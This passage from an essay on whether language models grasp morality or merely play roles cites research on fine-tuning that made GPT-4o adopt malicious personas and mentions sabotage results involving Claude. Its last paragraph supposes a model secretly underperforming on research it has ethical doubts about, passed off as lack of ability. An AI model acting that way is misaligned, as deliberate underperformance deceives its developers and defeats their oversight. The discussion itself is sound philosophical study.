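Evidence from inside a model favours this second account. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after such training. The feature that best controlled the effect responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored the model's behaviour. The results with Claude's name also favour this account, since a change of name should not affect whether sabotage is wrong.

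The two readings are compatible, however. To play a malicious character convincingly, a network has to know which acts and opinions go together, and knowing this is a large part of understanding good and bad in general. The idea of a role adds that this knowledge does not commit the model to acting well or badly. The same network can use what it knows about betrayal to avoid it or to commit it, as philosophers imagine an amoralist could, and a fairly small amount of training can determine which it does.

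People's characters can also change for the worse, but a month of writing careless code would not usually lead a programmer to admire dictators. While a model is playing its usual role, its conduct may still depend on the right considerations, and a user who gets good advice about the novel is no worse off because the model could have played a different character. But in that case the competence belongs to the role, and there is less reason to expect it in a situation that prompts the model to play another.

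A model could also act on a moral judgement without revealing it. For example, if it had ethical doubts about a piece of research, it might deliberately do the work badly, and its developers could mistake this for a lack of ability.
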